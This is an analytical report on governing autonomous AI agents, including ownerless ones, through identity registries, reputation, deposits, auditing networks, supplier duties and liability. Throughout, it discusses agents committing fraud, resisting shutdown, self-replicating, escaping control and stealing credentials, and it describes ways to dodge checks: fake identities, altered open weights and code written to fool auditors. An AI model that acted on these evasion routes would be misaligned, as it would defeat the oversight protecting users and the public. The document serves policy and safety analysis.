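An agent identifier is a number or key that stays with an agent over time, usually with a description attached. Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents find each other and delegate work, uses descriptions called Agent Cards, which list an agent's abilities, network address and origin. Allen and colleagues point out that agents' owners make these claims themselves and that nobody else necessarily vouches for them. The trading agent's user could falsely claim on its card that the agent has never lost money.

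An identifier is therefore only as informative as the checks its issuer makes. A company that inspects the owner's passport can link an agent to a person, whereas a smart contract that gives an identifier to anyone who pays a fee cannot. Some companies call checks on an agent and its owner "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Payment systems can also record what the owner has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed credentials to limit what an agent may spend on a user's behalf, according to Shen and colleagues.

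Designers also have to choose what the identifier points to, because this determines who suffers when somebody blocks it.

| What it points to | Effect of blocking it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person or company | The owner loses access, whichever agent they use | Some agents may have no owner, and the owner loses privacy |
| A model or family of models | Every agent that runs the model loses access | It punishes agents that did nothing wrong |
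| One running copy of an agent | Only that copy loses access | The owner can start another copy with a new identifier |

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) cites a proposal by Chan and co-authors to identify individual running copies of an AI model, particularly where agents handle financial transactions or interact with people. A customer could then tell a trading agent apart from thousands of others that run the same model. The identifier can also include a link to the copy's owner, if there is one.

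### Agents without an owner

The Hyperdimensional essay *On the Loose* argues that agents need identifiers even when they have no human owner. It compares these identifiers to the Social Security number that an American child receives and keeps for life. When an agent acts for a person, the essay says, everybody in the transaction should be able to see whose agent it is. If an ownerless agent committed a crime, others could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could go on trading.

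The essay favours this over a ban on ownerless agents, which would deprive them of legal ways to pay their rent and push them towards crime. It says the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse in a similar way. But the incentive to obey the law works only if legal work pays enough, and the essay predicts that competition will push the price of simple online work down to subsistence level and that crime will be more profitable at least sometimes.

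A shared blacklist could greatly affect an agent that depends on suppliers, because one entry could lead all 50 machine owners in the earlier example to refuse the agent at once. Whoever kept the list would have the same kind of power as the maintainers of shared block lists on Mastodon.

The essay also considers blacklisting whole families of models. It expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years, and this policy would give them a strong incentive to build well-behaved successors, because a badly behaved one could lead to every agent in the family losing access to the legal economy. The essay accepts that the threshold would have to be much higher than one offence. If 10,000 agents ran the same model and each had a 0.1% chance of committing fraud in a year, the chance of at least one fraud would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Somebody could also evade the blacklist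 by slightly altering the parameters of an open-weight model and presenting the result as a new model.

The essay suggests barring ownerless agents, even those with a clean record, from buying land and buildings and from controlling physical equipment. An agent could operate a bulldozer, for example, only if a person were responsible for it. According to the essay, nobody is close to building such an identification system, and the US government probably could not lead the work because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

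### The privacy objection

A lifelong identifier could expose the people who use agents. If the trading agent attached the same number to every payment, anyone who linked one payment to its user could trace all the others on the public ledger. If the identifiers of the user's other agents also led back to the user, an observer might learn what the user read, bought and wrote.

*On the Loose* proposes limiting this by separating speech from other activities. People should still be able to post anonymously, but not to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. A social network could check that a person had opened an account without learning who.

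Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, may make such checks possible. Allen and colleagues suggest that agents could use them to show that they belong to an approved list without revealing which member they are. But a customer who learns only that the trading agent is on the list cannot warn others about that particular agent. The system would need a way to exclude offenders that nobody could use to identify people who had done nothing wrong.

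### ERC-8004 and its three registers

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and Shen and colleagues describe it as the first widely deployed standard of its kind. It has three registers, which the trading agent and its customer could use as follows:

1. The agent's user enters it in the identity register. The register issues a unique digital token for the agent, with a link to a file that describes it.
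2. The customer finds the agent there and looks it up in the reputation register, where earlier customers have left feedback.
3. The customer checks the validation register for the results of any checks that others have made of the agent's work.
4. After the job, the customer adds feedback for the next customer to read.

By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 registered identities on 16 blockchains. They conclude that many people have adopted the standards for agents but little economic activity passes through them. On Base, one of these blockchains, they counted 432,913 payments through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services automatically. That is fewer than one payment per identity, although agents can also pay in other ways and on other blockchains. One person can register many identities, as owners did on Moltbook, so the count doesn't measure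 how many independent agents there are.

Feedback stored on a blockchain is hard to delete, but it can still be false. Suppose 40 real customers give the trading agent an average of 2 stars out of 5. Its user then registers 200 more identities and has each one give the agent 5 stars, which raises the average to 4.5. If each identity costs a dollar, the user spends 200 dollars. Counting only feedback from paying customers would help less than it seems to, because the user could pay the agent from the false accounts and get the money back, minus transaction fees.

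Even honest feedback comes too late to protect the first person an agent harms. Allen and colleagues add that customers may struggle to trace some kinds of harm, such as a leak of private data, to the agent that caused it. Reputation systems also tend to favour established agents over newcomers. Many practical improvements to these systems rely on trusted authorities to decide which feedback counts, which undermines the claim that customers need not trust anyone.

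### What attestation adds

Unless somebody has broken into the TEE, attestation shows customers which program an agent runs, but not whether that program is designed to deceive them. The trading agent's program could contain an instruction to buy a token before recommending it, and a genuine attestation would still confirm that this program was running.

If the user keeps the program secret, the customer learns even less, because the attestation contains only the fingerprint of a program the customer has never seen. Zero-knowledge proofs do not fully solve this problem. Allen and colleagues explain that somebody could prove that a secret program has a certain property, but the customer would not know whether the agent they were dealing with ran that program. Properties that matter to customers, such as the absence of security flaws, are also hard to express mathematically.

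Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE reads the agent's secret program and scores its safety. The TEE ties the score to the program's fingerprint, so the customer can check that the score belongs to that agent. They leave open how reliable the score would be, since a programmer could write code to fool the model. The score would also not cover what the agent has stored in its memory since it started.

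### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit gives the customer some protection without a long record of good behaviour. The trading agent would lock money in a smart contract and lose it if somebody proved that it had cheated. Suppose it gains G by cheating, others detect this with probability p, and it then loses its deposit S:

average result of cheating = G − p × S

If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

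S ≥ G ÷ p

If it could steal 10,000 dollars and had a 20% chance of being found out, the deposit would have to be at least 10,000 ÷ 0.2 = 50,000 dollars. The required amount depends heavily on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed to deter a 10,000-dollar theft |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11,111 dollars |
| 50% | 20,000 dollars |
| 20% | 50,000 dollars |
| 5% | 200,000 dollars |

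These figures apply if the agent keeps the stolen money even when others detect the theft. If it had to return the money, the deposit could fall to G × (1 − p) ÷ p, or 40,000 dollars at a 20% chance of detection. That is still four times the trading agent's savings of 10,000 dollars. For a small agent, better detection may therefore be more practical than a larger deposit.

The prospect of losing future business can replace part of the deposit. If exposure would also cost the agent future earnings F, the condition becomes:

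S ≥ G ÷ p − F

Suppose the trading agent earns 500 dollars a month in fees and expects to continue for two years. It would lose 12,000 dollars of future earnings, so a deposit of 38,000 dollars would be enough. But if it could win back its customers under a new name within three months, it would lose only 1,500 dollars, and the deposit would have to be 48,500 dollars. An agent that was about to close would have no future earnings to lose.

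The deposit also has to cover everything the agent could steal before anyone seizes the deposit. If the agent held 10,000 dollars for each of five customers and could take all of it at once, G would be 50,000 dollars and the required deposit would be 250,000 dollars.

#### Harm larger than the deposit

The deposit needed to deter an agent depends on what it could gain, while the money needed to compensate victims depends on what they lose. Suppose the trading agent earns 10,000 dollars from a false tip that costs its followers 80,000. A deposit of 50,000 dollars might be enough to deter it, but if it goes ahead anyway, the deposit covers only five-eighths of the followers' losses.

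A deposit cannot deter a fault, because the agent gains nothing from the fault. It also may not deter an agent hijacked by hidden instructions. But if the deposit belongs to the agent's owner, the owner has a reason to test the agent and protect it against such attacks. Allen and colleagues argue that agents respond less than people to financial, legal and reputational concerns, so misconduct needs an explicit cost. That cost matters only if it affects what the agent or its owner decides.

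#### Wrong verdicts

Deposits become less attractive to honest agents if the people who judge them make mistakes. Suppose an honest agent loses its deposit with probability q on each job. Its average loss is q × S, so cheating is unprofitable only when:

S ≥ G ÷ (p − q)

If q is 5% and the other numbers stay the same, the required deposit rises from 50,000 dollars to about 66,700. An honest agent would then lose about 3,300 dollars per job on average, so few would accept a job unless the fee were very large.

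Ethereum avoids most of this problem when it penalises validators. Two contradictory votes signed by the same validator prove the offence, and any computer can check them. But somebody has to judge the evidence to decide whether the trading agent stole from its customer or merely made a bad investment. Designers of deposit systems must therefore choose who judges, how others can correct the judges' mistakes, and what stops the judges from taking bribes.

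### A proposed global registry

Chaffer and colleagues propose combining identity, reputation and deposits in a framework called ETHOS. Each agent would have an entry in a global blockchain registry, with one of four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. They give financial management as an example of high risk, so the trading agent would face audits, continuous monitoring and compulsory insurance.

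An agent that met the required standards would receive a certificate as a digital token that it could not transfer to another agent. Data services would post reports on the agent's performance to the blockchain. People who had put down deposits would check these reports, earning rewards for accurate work and losing money for approving false data. Smart contracts could then change the agent's risk level or withdraw its certificate. A DAO would set the rules, possibly giving experts more votes on questions in their field. Independent verifiers would examine the evidence in disputes.

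Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that ETHOS is an untested design and warn that some of its parts may be incompatible. They suggest a trial in a particular industry, such as finance.

Insurance can supplement deposits by paying for harm that an agent caused by accident or could not afford to cover. Chaffer and colleagues expect safer agents to pay lower premiums, which would reward their owners for reducing risk. But insurers would first need enough data on agents' accidents to set reasonable prices.

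Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Chaffer and colleagues write that penalties could include freezing an agent's deployment, but a smart contract cannot switch off a program on somebody else's machine. Withdrawing the trading agent's certificate would stop the agent only if the machine's owner or the agent's customers checked the certificate and refused to deal with the agent. The proposal also depends on people agreeing about measures such as fairness and effect on society, which are much harder to verify than a payment.

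### The TRUST auditing network

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, describe a more detailed system for judging AI, in which paid auditors examine the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes down:

1. Software divides the reasoning into small pieces, so that no auditor sees all of it.
2. Programs check calculations, language models check ordinary reasoning, and human experts check the hardest pieces.
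3. Auditors submit sealed votes and reveal them only after voting closes, so that they cannot copy each other.
4. A piece passes if auditors with about two-thirds of the deposited money approve it.
5. Auditors who agreed with the result earn a reward. Those who disagreed may lose money, especially if they have a poor record.

An agent could also ask the network for permission before a sensitive action, such as a payment. This would be a form of human approval with a panel of strangers, some of them programs, in place of the user.

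#### The incentives

The system cannot directly observe whether a vote was right, so it counts a vote as correct if it matches the result. In the main example, the reward for a correct vote is 6 and the penalty is 8. A human auditor who makes honest mistakes 30% of the time, and pays the penalty for half of them, earns on average:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

An auditor who always votes wrongly loses 4 on average. Huang and colleagues prove that honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose money if certain conditions hold. Their own example initially failed one condition because it set the minimum chance of a penalty at 20%, below the required 33%, so they raised it to 35%.

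The proof assumes that malicious auditors always vote wrongly, but a cleverer one would vote honestly until somebody offered a bribe. With the corrected numbers, an auditor with a perfect record earns 3.36 on average from an honest vote and loses 2.80 from a dishonest one, so any bribe above 6.16 would be worth taking. The units may be dollars, which would fit the paper's estimate of 1 to 10 dollars for a human check. In that case, bribing a panel of five would cost about 31 dollars, which is very little if the panel is deciding whether the trading agent may move its customer's 10,000 dollars.

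Huang and colleagues select auditors at random and keep votes sealed, which would make it harder to find the right people to bribe. They also rely on auditors wanting to protect their records. But their penalty depends on what auditors earn, whereas the deposit condition requires it to reflect what somebody could gain from a wrong verdict. If enough auditors took the bribe, their votes would become the official result, so they would collect the reward while the honest auditors risked the penalty.

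#### The evidence

Another of the paper's calculations appears to be wrong. Huang and colleagues consider a panel of five human auditors, of whom four must vote correctly for a sound piece of reasoning to pass. Each has a 10% chance of being malicious, and honest auditors are right 70% of the time. The paper gives the panel an 84.7% chance of passing the piece. But each auditor votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the paper's own formula gives:

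5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.39

A panel like this would therefore reject most of the sound reasoning it examined. Larger panels or better auditors could improve the result, but the paper's broader safety guarantees depend on the same kind of pass rate.

Huang and colleagues also report testing TRUST on two sets of tasks for agents. When TRUST supervised the agents, the share of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. The results are promising, but the paper describes the experiment in only a few lines. It reports an average delay of 0.34 seconds, although a typical audit without human experts takes 7.5 seconds, so perhaps only a small share of the actions received a full audit. Huang and colleagues support the use of deposits with the proof and worked examples, not with a trial in which auditors could lose their own money.

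Some of the design is also only a sketch. A sample smart contract is supposed to require two approvals for sensitive actions, but it checks only that the request lists two addresses, so an agent could fill them in itself without the owners' agreement.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if a third or more of the auditors are malicious, and that language models used as auditors may share the same blind spots. They also warn that splitting the reasoning into pieces can hide errors that span several pieces, as in the invoice example.

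### When an agent discards its identity

The main objection to all these systems is that an agent with a bad reputation can start again under a new name. If the trading agent stole its customer's money and lost its good ratings, it could create a new blockchain account for free and register again, and a blacklist of old identifiers would not block the new account.

Blockchains faced a similar problem from the start, because one person could open thousands of accounts to outvote everybody else. As Allen and colleagues explain, they solved it by tying influence to computing power or deposited money instead of the number of accounts. Designers can treat agents in a similar way by making each new identity expensive or by giving it few privileges at first. Discarding identities then stops being profitable when:

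cost of a new identity ≥ what a newcomer can steal

Suppose a new agent may hold no more than 200 dollars of customers' money in its first three months, and that registering costs a non-refundable 250 dollars. An agent that stole 200 dollars and then registered again would lose 50 dollars each time, even if customers didn't recognise it under its new name.

Honest newcomers pay for this protection too. If the trading agent charged 2% for managing 200 dollars, it would earn 4 dollars and might take years to recover its registration fee. Established agents would then face less competition and could charge more. Huang and colleagues admit that new auditors face a similar problem, because having no record makes it harder for them to join the network. A refundable deposit would be fairer to an honest newcomer than a fee, but only if the newcomer could afford to lock the money away.

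A thief could still behave well until the limit rose to 10,000 dollars and then steal that amount. To prevent this, the limit should rise only as far as the agent's deposit and future earnings can cover under the deposit condition. A thief might also skip the wait by buying an established identity. Non-transferable certificates, like those in ETHOS, would make this harder, but a seller who could copy the agent's private key could still hand over the whole account.

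Identity, reputation and deposits work only against agents that need somebody's trust. They don't stop an agent that steals by exploiting flaws in smart contracts. That agent would still have to rent a machine and spend the stolen money, so its suppliers might be able to ask who was behind it.

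## Duties on suppliers of computing power, payments and models

A supplier has little reason to ask who is behind an account as long as the customer pays. Governments could change this by requiring suppliers to check their customers, watch for warning signs, refuse or freeze some accounts, and report what they find. Such rules can work even if an agent has no owner, because it still has to get processors, a connection and a model from somewhere.

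By naming the suppliers who have to act, a law could partly reverse the spread of responsibility across layers that Hu and Rong describe.

| Point of leverage | Who would have the duty | What they could have to do | What they can observe | What the agent could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud hosts, owners of rented machines, sellers of chips | Identify large customers and refuse those without a responsible person | Who pays, how much they rent and when | A host in another country or on a decentralised network |
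| Payments | Exchanges, payment firms, stablecoin issuers | Identify customers, report suspicious payments, freeze accounts | Amounts, accounts and often the customer's name | Tokens that no company can freeze |
| Network access and domain names | Internet providers and sellers of domain names | Disconnect an address or suspend a name | Which addresses exchange data, or who bought a name | Another provider or another name |
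| Model weights | Companies that train models | Test models before release and withhold dangerous ones | What a model can do, but not how people later use it | An older model, or one from a developer abroad |

### What CNAS recommends

The CNAS report on sovereign agents makes eight recommendations, several of which concern suppliers. According to Digi24 and Novosti, they include the following:

- AI developers and government agencies should test for sovereign agents and build secure environments in which to study them.
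- Government and industry should form a joint working group.
- New laws should strengthen security at critical points such as identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems.
- The United States should lead international efforts to limit the release of open-weight models.
- People who release sovereign agents should be liable for the harm these agents cause.

Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, adds that CNAS wants laws on transparency and incident reporting, and kill switches that developers build with agencies. The source is a humorous blog post by an AI agent, so it is weaker evidence of what CNAS proposed.

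Hermes also lists seven abilities that CNAS associates with sovereign agents. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted and change its own goals. The other five abilities are acquiring resources, increasing its numbers, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. Suppliers have the most influence over hosting and resources, and very little over whether an agent changes its goals.

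### Running costs as a limit

Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a language model needs expensive processors and electricity for every answer. According to Hyperdimensional's essay, this need is the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply.

MiniMax M2.5 reportedly costs one dollar an hour to run, and at that rate the trading agent would pay 24 dollars a day in rent. If it earned 30 dollars a day and had to save 30 days' rent before starting a copy of itself, even a small rent increase would slow its growth considerably.

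| Daily rent | Daily surplus | Time needed to save for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 24.00 dollars | 6.00 dollars | 120 days |
| 26.40 dollars (10% more) | 3.60 dollars | 220 days |
| 28.80 dollars (20% more) | 1.20 dollars | 720 days |
| 30.00 dollars (25% more) | None | It can never afford one |

Qu and colleagues suggest "economic frictions" for fully automated participation in the economy, which could mean a fee on accounts that no person manages. Such a fee would work well against agents that barely cover their costs, but less well against more profitable ones. If the trading agent earned 300 dollars a day, it could pay for a copy in less than three days at the original rent, and a 25% rent increase would add less than a day.

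Computing power may become more expensive without any new law. According to a summary in CNAS's *Reports*, the production of AI chips in 2026 limits how much computing capacity can be built. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that demand from AI systems could make computing power ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, according to a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At ten times the price, the trading agent would pay 240 dollars a day and soon run out of money. But if demand rises because AI systems' work pays well, some agents may earn enough to afford the higher price.

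Running costs also don't limit an agent that uses stolen computing power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole passwords and access keys, according to Hermes. An agent with the password to a company's cloud account could run at that company's expense, and the cloud host would see a customer whose identity it had already checked. Protecting accounts against theft therefore matters as much as checking new customers.

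### Checks on buyers of computing power

A US rule shows how a government can make suppliers ask about their customers, although it targets companies linked to China, not AI agents. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the rule to stop these companies from renting advanced chips that they are barred from buying (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

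The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the checks pass from one supplier to the next:

1. A company that exports advanced chips asks the foreign data centre receiving them how it checks its customers, and keeps a record of the answer.
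2. The data centre finds out whether companies covered by the rule own or control any of its customers, directly or through others.
3. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.
4. If the data centre would give these companies more than a set amount of computing power, the supplier needs a US licence.

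The licence requirement can also apply to chips that a data centre installed before the rule existed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that companies already renting out more than the permitted amount have 90 days to obtain a licence.

#### Too high a threshold for one agent

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The large open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16, or about 2% as many. Even if the rule covered agents without owners, a single one would fall far below the threshold.

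A rule for agents would therefore need a much lower threshold, perhaps 16 processors, and a different test. A data centre could require every customer above that threshold to name a person responsible for the account. But 16 processors is a normal order for a university laboratory or a small company, so many lawful customers would have to identify themselves. A trading agent using a small model on one processor would still escape the check.

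Qu and colleagues also propose monitoring for unusual purchases of computing power by automated systems. A host could look for an account that keeps renting machines although nobody logs in. This would be weak evidence by itself, because ordinary companies also let software rent extra machines when their websites are busy.

Checks are hardest to impose on decentralised compute networks, where customers don't need an account. A law could make every machine owner check customers, but inspecting 50 owners in different countries would be slow and expensive. The developers of the software that matches jobs with machines could add one check for all 50, if a government could identify the developers and the owners installed the update. The check would have to be on the customer rather than the job, because an owner cannot see what runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

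#### Whether buyers just move elsewhere

One objection is that strict suppliers lose customers to lax ones. This happened after the United States tightened its controls on selling chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. It seemed legal for data centres there to rent the chips' computing power to Chinese companies. A new rule on remote access came about three years after the October 2023 rule that restricted exports to third countries on behalf of Chinese companies.

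Supporters of controls can reply that the new rule applies to the chips wherever they are. A data centre in Malaysia still needs American technology, so the US government can set conditions on what it does with the chips. A lax host could lose its supply. This works less well for chips that private owners already have, including the gaming hardware on some decentralised networks. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that governments in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf are building their own computing clusters and models, though many have limited capacity to carry out their ambitious plans. Over time, this could give buyers more alternatives to American suppliers.

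Driving agents to other suppliers can still be useful if those suppliers are expensive or unreliable. The trading agent would have no surplus left if lax hosts charged it 25% more, but it would lose little by moving if they charged the same. Agents can also move much faster than companies can build data centres, and Qu and colleagues warn that this weakens rules tied to one place or organisation.

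The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had said that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. Either fact could help a company challenge the rule in court.

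### Checks on payments

Exchanges that swap digital tokens for ordinary money often know their customers' names and can refuse a transaction. Governments can require them to identify customers, report suspicious activity and freeze accounts. The trading agent could avoid exchanges by earning tokens and using them to rent a machine. But the machine's owner has to pay for electricity, usually in ordinary money, so will probably need an exchange at some point.

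A government could therefore act against the agent through the owner of the machine it runs on. Suppose investigators know that a blockchain account belongs to an agent that steals from people. They tell exchanges to refuse tokens from that account, even tokens that have passed through other hands. A machine owner who accepts these tokens may then be unable to sell them, which is a reason to turn the agent away. Exchanges put similar pressure on users of Tornado Cash by blocking payments connected with it.

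The machine owner may have done nothing wrong. If the agent is one of 40 customers who pay the same rent, its payments make up 2.5% of the owner's income. An exchange that froze the owner's whole account would punish them for a customer they could not identify. It would be more proportionate to freeze only the tokens that came from the agent, but the exchange would then have to trace the source of each payment, which would be harder if the agent had used a service like Tornado Cash.

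More checks also mean more surveillance of people who have nothing to do with agents. An exchange that links names to blockchain accounts can see where its customers send money, and a cloud host that records identities may reveal that a journalist or political group rents a server. Criminals may steal these records, and governments may use them for purposes the original law did not mention.

Defenders of checks can reduce this risk by applying them only to large accounts, limiting how long suppliers keep records, and requiring a court order before anyone else can see them. These are good safeguards, but they conflict with the aim of catching small agents. The trading agent's rent is 24 dollars a day, or about 730 dollars a month, and many ordinary customers spend that much too.

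### Network access and domain names

A domain name is a website's readable address, which its owner registers through a company called a registrar. If the trading agent attracted investors through its own website, the registrar could suspend the name, and investors who typed it in would no longer reach the site. Registrars could also be required to verify who buys a name. An internet provider could go further and disconnect the machine.

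Suspending the domain name would not affect the agent's trading, because the agent doesn't need a website to send orders to a blockchain. The agent could also register another name or direct customers to a social media page. The registrar therefore has the most power when the agent has spent months building trust in a particular name, especially if the agent is imitating a real company and a new name would expose the imitation.

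According to Hermes, CNAS's proposed working group is modelled on the one in which Microsoft, Google, internet providers and others worked together against Conficker, a computer worm that spread widely in 2009. Much of that earlier group's work was registering or blocking the domain names that infected computers would contact for instructions. This kept the worm's makers from using many of the computers, although the worm remained on them.

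The defenders could do this because they had worked out in advance which names the worm would try. They could not predict an agent's choices as reliably, since an agent can change its plans. But competing companies did coordinate across many countries, as a group trying to stop a widely distributed agent would also have to do.

### Restrictions on open weights

Before anyone can build an agent with a model, the company that trained it has to decide whether to publish its parameters. A government could require the company to test whether the model can earn money, obtain computing power and keep itself running without help. If the model can do all three, the company would have to withhold the parameters or delay their release. It could still sell access to the model and cut off any agent that misused it.

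A restriction by the United States alone would leave most of the supply of open-weight models in place. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes Chinese laboratories as the world's dominant publishers of these models, which explains why CNAS wants an international effort. According to a summary on CNAS's *Featured Reports* page, Beijing announced draft export controls in late 2026 that signalled a possible shift away from its support for open-weight models. The draft may be aimed more at keeping technology in China than at agents, but a ban on exporting model parameters would limit the supply either way.

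Stanford FSI suggests governments may become more willing to cooperate if powerful models spread widely and cause serious harm across borders, such as failures of critical infrastructure. That would be a poor time to start restricting open weights, because the models that caused the harm would already have been widely copied.

Restrictions would also harm research. Scientists who have a model's parameters can study its inner workings or retrain it for a new purpose, neither of which they can do freely through a company's website. CIGI gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers at McGill University in Montreal made by training a Chinese open-weight model further on 20 African languages. A commercial developer might never have done this work. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* mentions a 2026 open letter on the importance of open-weight models.

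A narrower rule that restricted only the most capable models could protect much of this research. AfriqueQwen-14B, for example, has about 14 billion parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-R1. Governments could also give approved researchers access to restricted models in secure facilities. But small models keep improving, so a limit based on size would become outdated. Researchers without connections to large institutions might also have trouble getting approval.

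Hyperdimensional's essay opposes restrictions for another reason. It considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, so it suggests people may need more open-weight models to defend themselves. A small company under attack could run its own defensive agent without asking a model provider for permission. This is a serious argument if attackers already have equally good models. It is weaker for a new model that is much better than any open one, because publishing it would help attackers and defenders at the same time, and defenders may take months to fix the flaws it finds.

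### Whether a ban would push agents towards crime

If suppliers had to refuse every agent without an owner, law-abiding ones would lose their income too. Whether this would push them towards crime, as Hyperdimensional's essay predicts, depends on how much they could earn from it.

Suppose the trading agent can earn 30 dollars a day legally or 60 dollars a day by fraud, and pays 24 dollars in rent either way. If it commits fraud, it risks a freeze that costs it 1,000 dollars. Its average daily profit from fraud is:

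60 − 24 − 1,000 × daily chance of a freeze

Its profit from legal work is 6 dollars a day. An agent that cares only about its average profit would choose as follows:

| Daily chance of a freeze | Average profit from fraud | Choice if legal work is possible | Choice under a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 dollars | Fraud | Fraud |
| 3.3% | 3 dollars | Legal work | Fraud |
| 5% | A loss of 14 dollars | Legal work | Neither covers the rent |

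The ban pushes the agent towards crime only when the chance of a freeze is between 3% and 3.6%. Below that range, fraud is already more profitable than legal work, and above it, the agent cannot pay its rent by fraud either. The range would be wider if legal work paid better, but the essay expects legal earnings near subsistence level, which would narrow the range and weaken its argument.

Real agents would differ in what they could earn, so a ban could push some towards crime and bankrupt others. Some might also obey the law even when this put them at a disadvantage, because their developers had trained them to, and a ban would remove these agents first. The example supports spending on detection before deciding on a ban, since better detection makes fraud less attractive under either policy.

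A ban on releasing such agents would work differently, because it applies to people who can still choose not to release them. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. The threat of punishment might discourage some of them without taking lawful work away from existing agents. It would have little effect on people whose agents escape by accident or who can release them anonymously.

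### Technical options of last resort

CNAS also wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that prevention fails, according to Digi24. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme responses for the research organisation RAND. The paper considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat, which is far beyond anything the trading agent could do. It chose measures that one actor could in principle carry out quickly without waiting for others to agree:

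- A nuclear explosion at high altitude would send out an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. It could also damage the power grid and equipment that hospitals need, while copies of the AI elsewhere continued to run.
- A global internet shutdown would stop copies of the AI from communicating online, but it would also interrupt payments, emergency services and the work of the people trying to respond. A copy could continue to run on a machine that still had power.
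- A specialised AI could hunt for the rogue one. It would cause less damage if it worked, but it would need access to many computers, and a mistake could make it a second threat.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that RAND found none of the three reliable and warned of severe collateral damage. Duties on suppliers are much more precise. A host that switches off one machine may interrupt a few other customers, and an exchange that freezes one account may harm one innocent person. But these measures work only when somebody knows which machine or account to target, and they may be too slow against an AI already running in thousands of places.

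Identifying the source was also a problem in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that wrongly blamed another country could turn an accident into a conflict. Records from cloud hosts and exchanges could help investigators trace such an attack, but only if the suppliers were already keeping them when it began.

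## Legal responsibility when no one controls the agent

Records from cloud hosts and exchanges may lead investigators to the person who launched a harmful agent, but that person may be unable to stop it. Suppose the hardest-to-stop version of the trading agent posts a false tip that costs its followers 80,000 dollars. The user cannot obey a court order to switch the agent off because they kept no way to do so. They can still obey an order to compensate the followers, paying from an ordinary bank account while the agent carries on trading.

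Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, have a name for each problem. An accountability gap exists when nobody can find a person or organisation to hold responsible. An incapacitation gap exists when the responsible person cannot change or end the system. A case can have either gap, both or neither:

| | One party could stop the system | No single party could stop it |
|---|---|---|
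| Investigators know who is responsible | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Tornado Cash |
| Nobody knows who is responsible | The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, whose owner was anonymous | The trading agent in its hardest form, if its user launched it anonymously |

In 2024 a court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the service's smart contracts kept running. Hu and Rong conclude that either gap alone defeats any rule that works by telling somebody what to do, including licences, safety requirements and punishments.

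Legal responsibility can still be useful when no one controls the agent. A person who cannot stop an agent can still compensate its victims. Rules can also apply before launch, when the user can still decide whether to launch the agent. Pertsev's sentence and Roman Storm's conviction could also deter other developers.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

Philosophers were discussing who should be held responsible for computers' mistakes long before agents ran on blockchains. Hu and Rong draw on Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People usually blame someone who intended a harm, could have foreseen it or had control over it. If a machine learns to behave in ways nobody could predict, perhaps no one meets these conditions. For example, the trading agent's user told it to grow the money and may never have imagined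 that it would lie to its followers.

In 1980, Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands". When many people in an organisation contribute to a bad result, each may have done too little to deserve the blame. Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as normal, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

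Hu and Rong extend the problem of many hands to the layers of infrastructure under an agent, and write that accountability "systematically evaporates" through them. Each supplier, from the cable company to the machine's owner, can reasonably say that it did not choose what the agent did and that the fault lies elsewhere. Nobody can sue or fine the agent at the top, because the law does not recognise it as a person.

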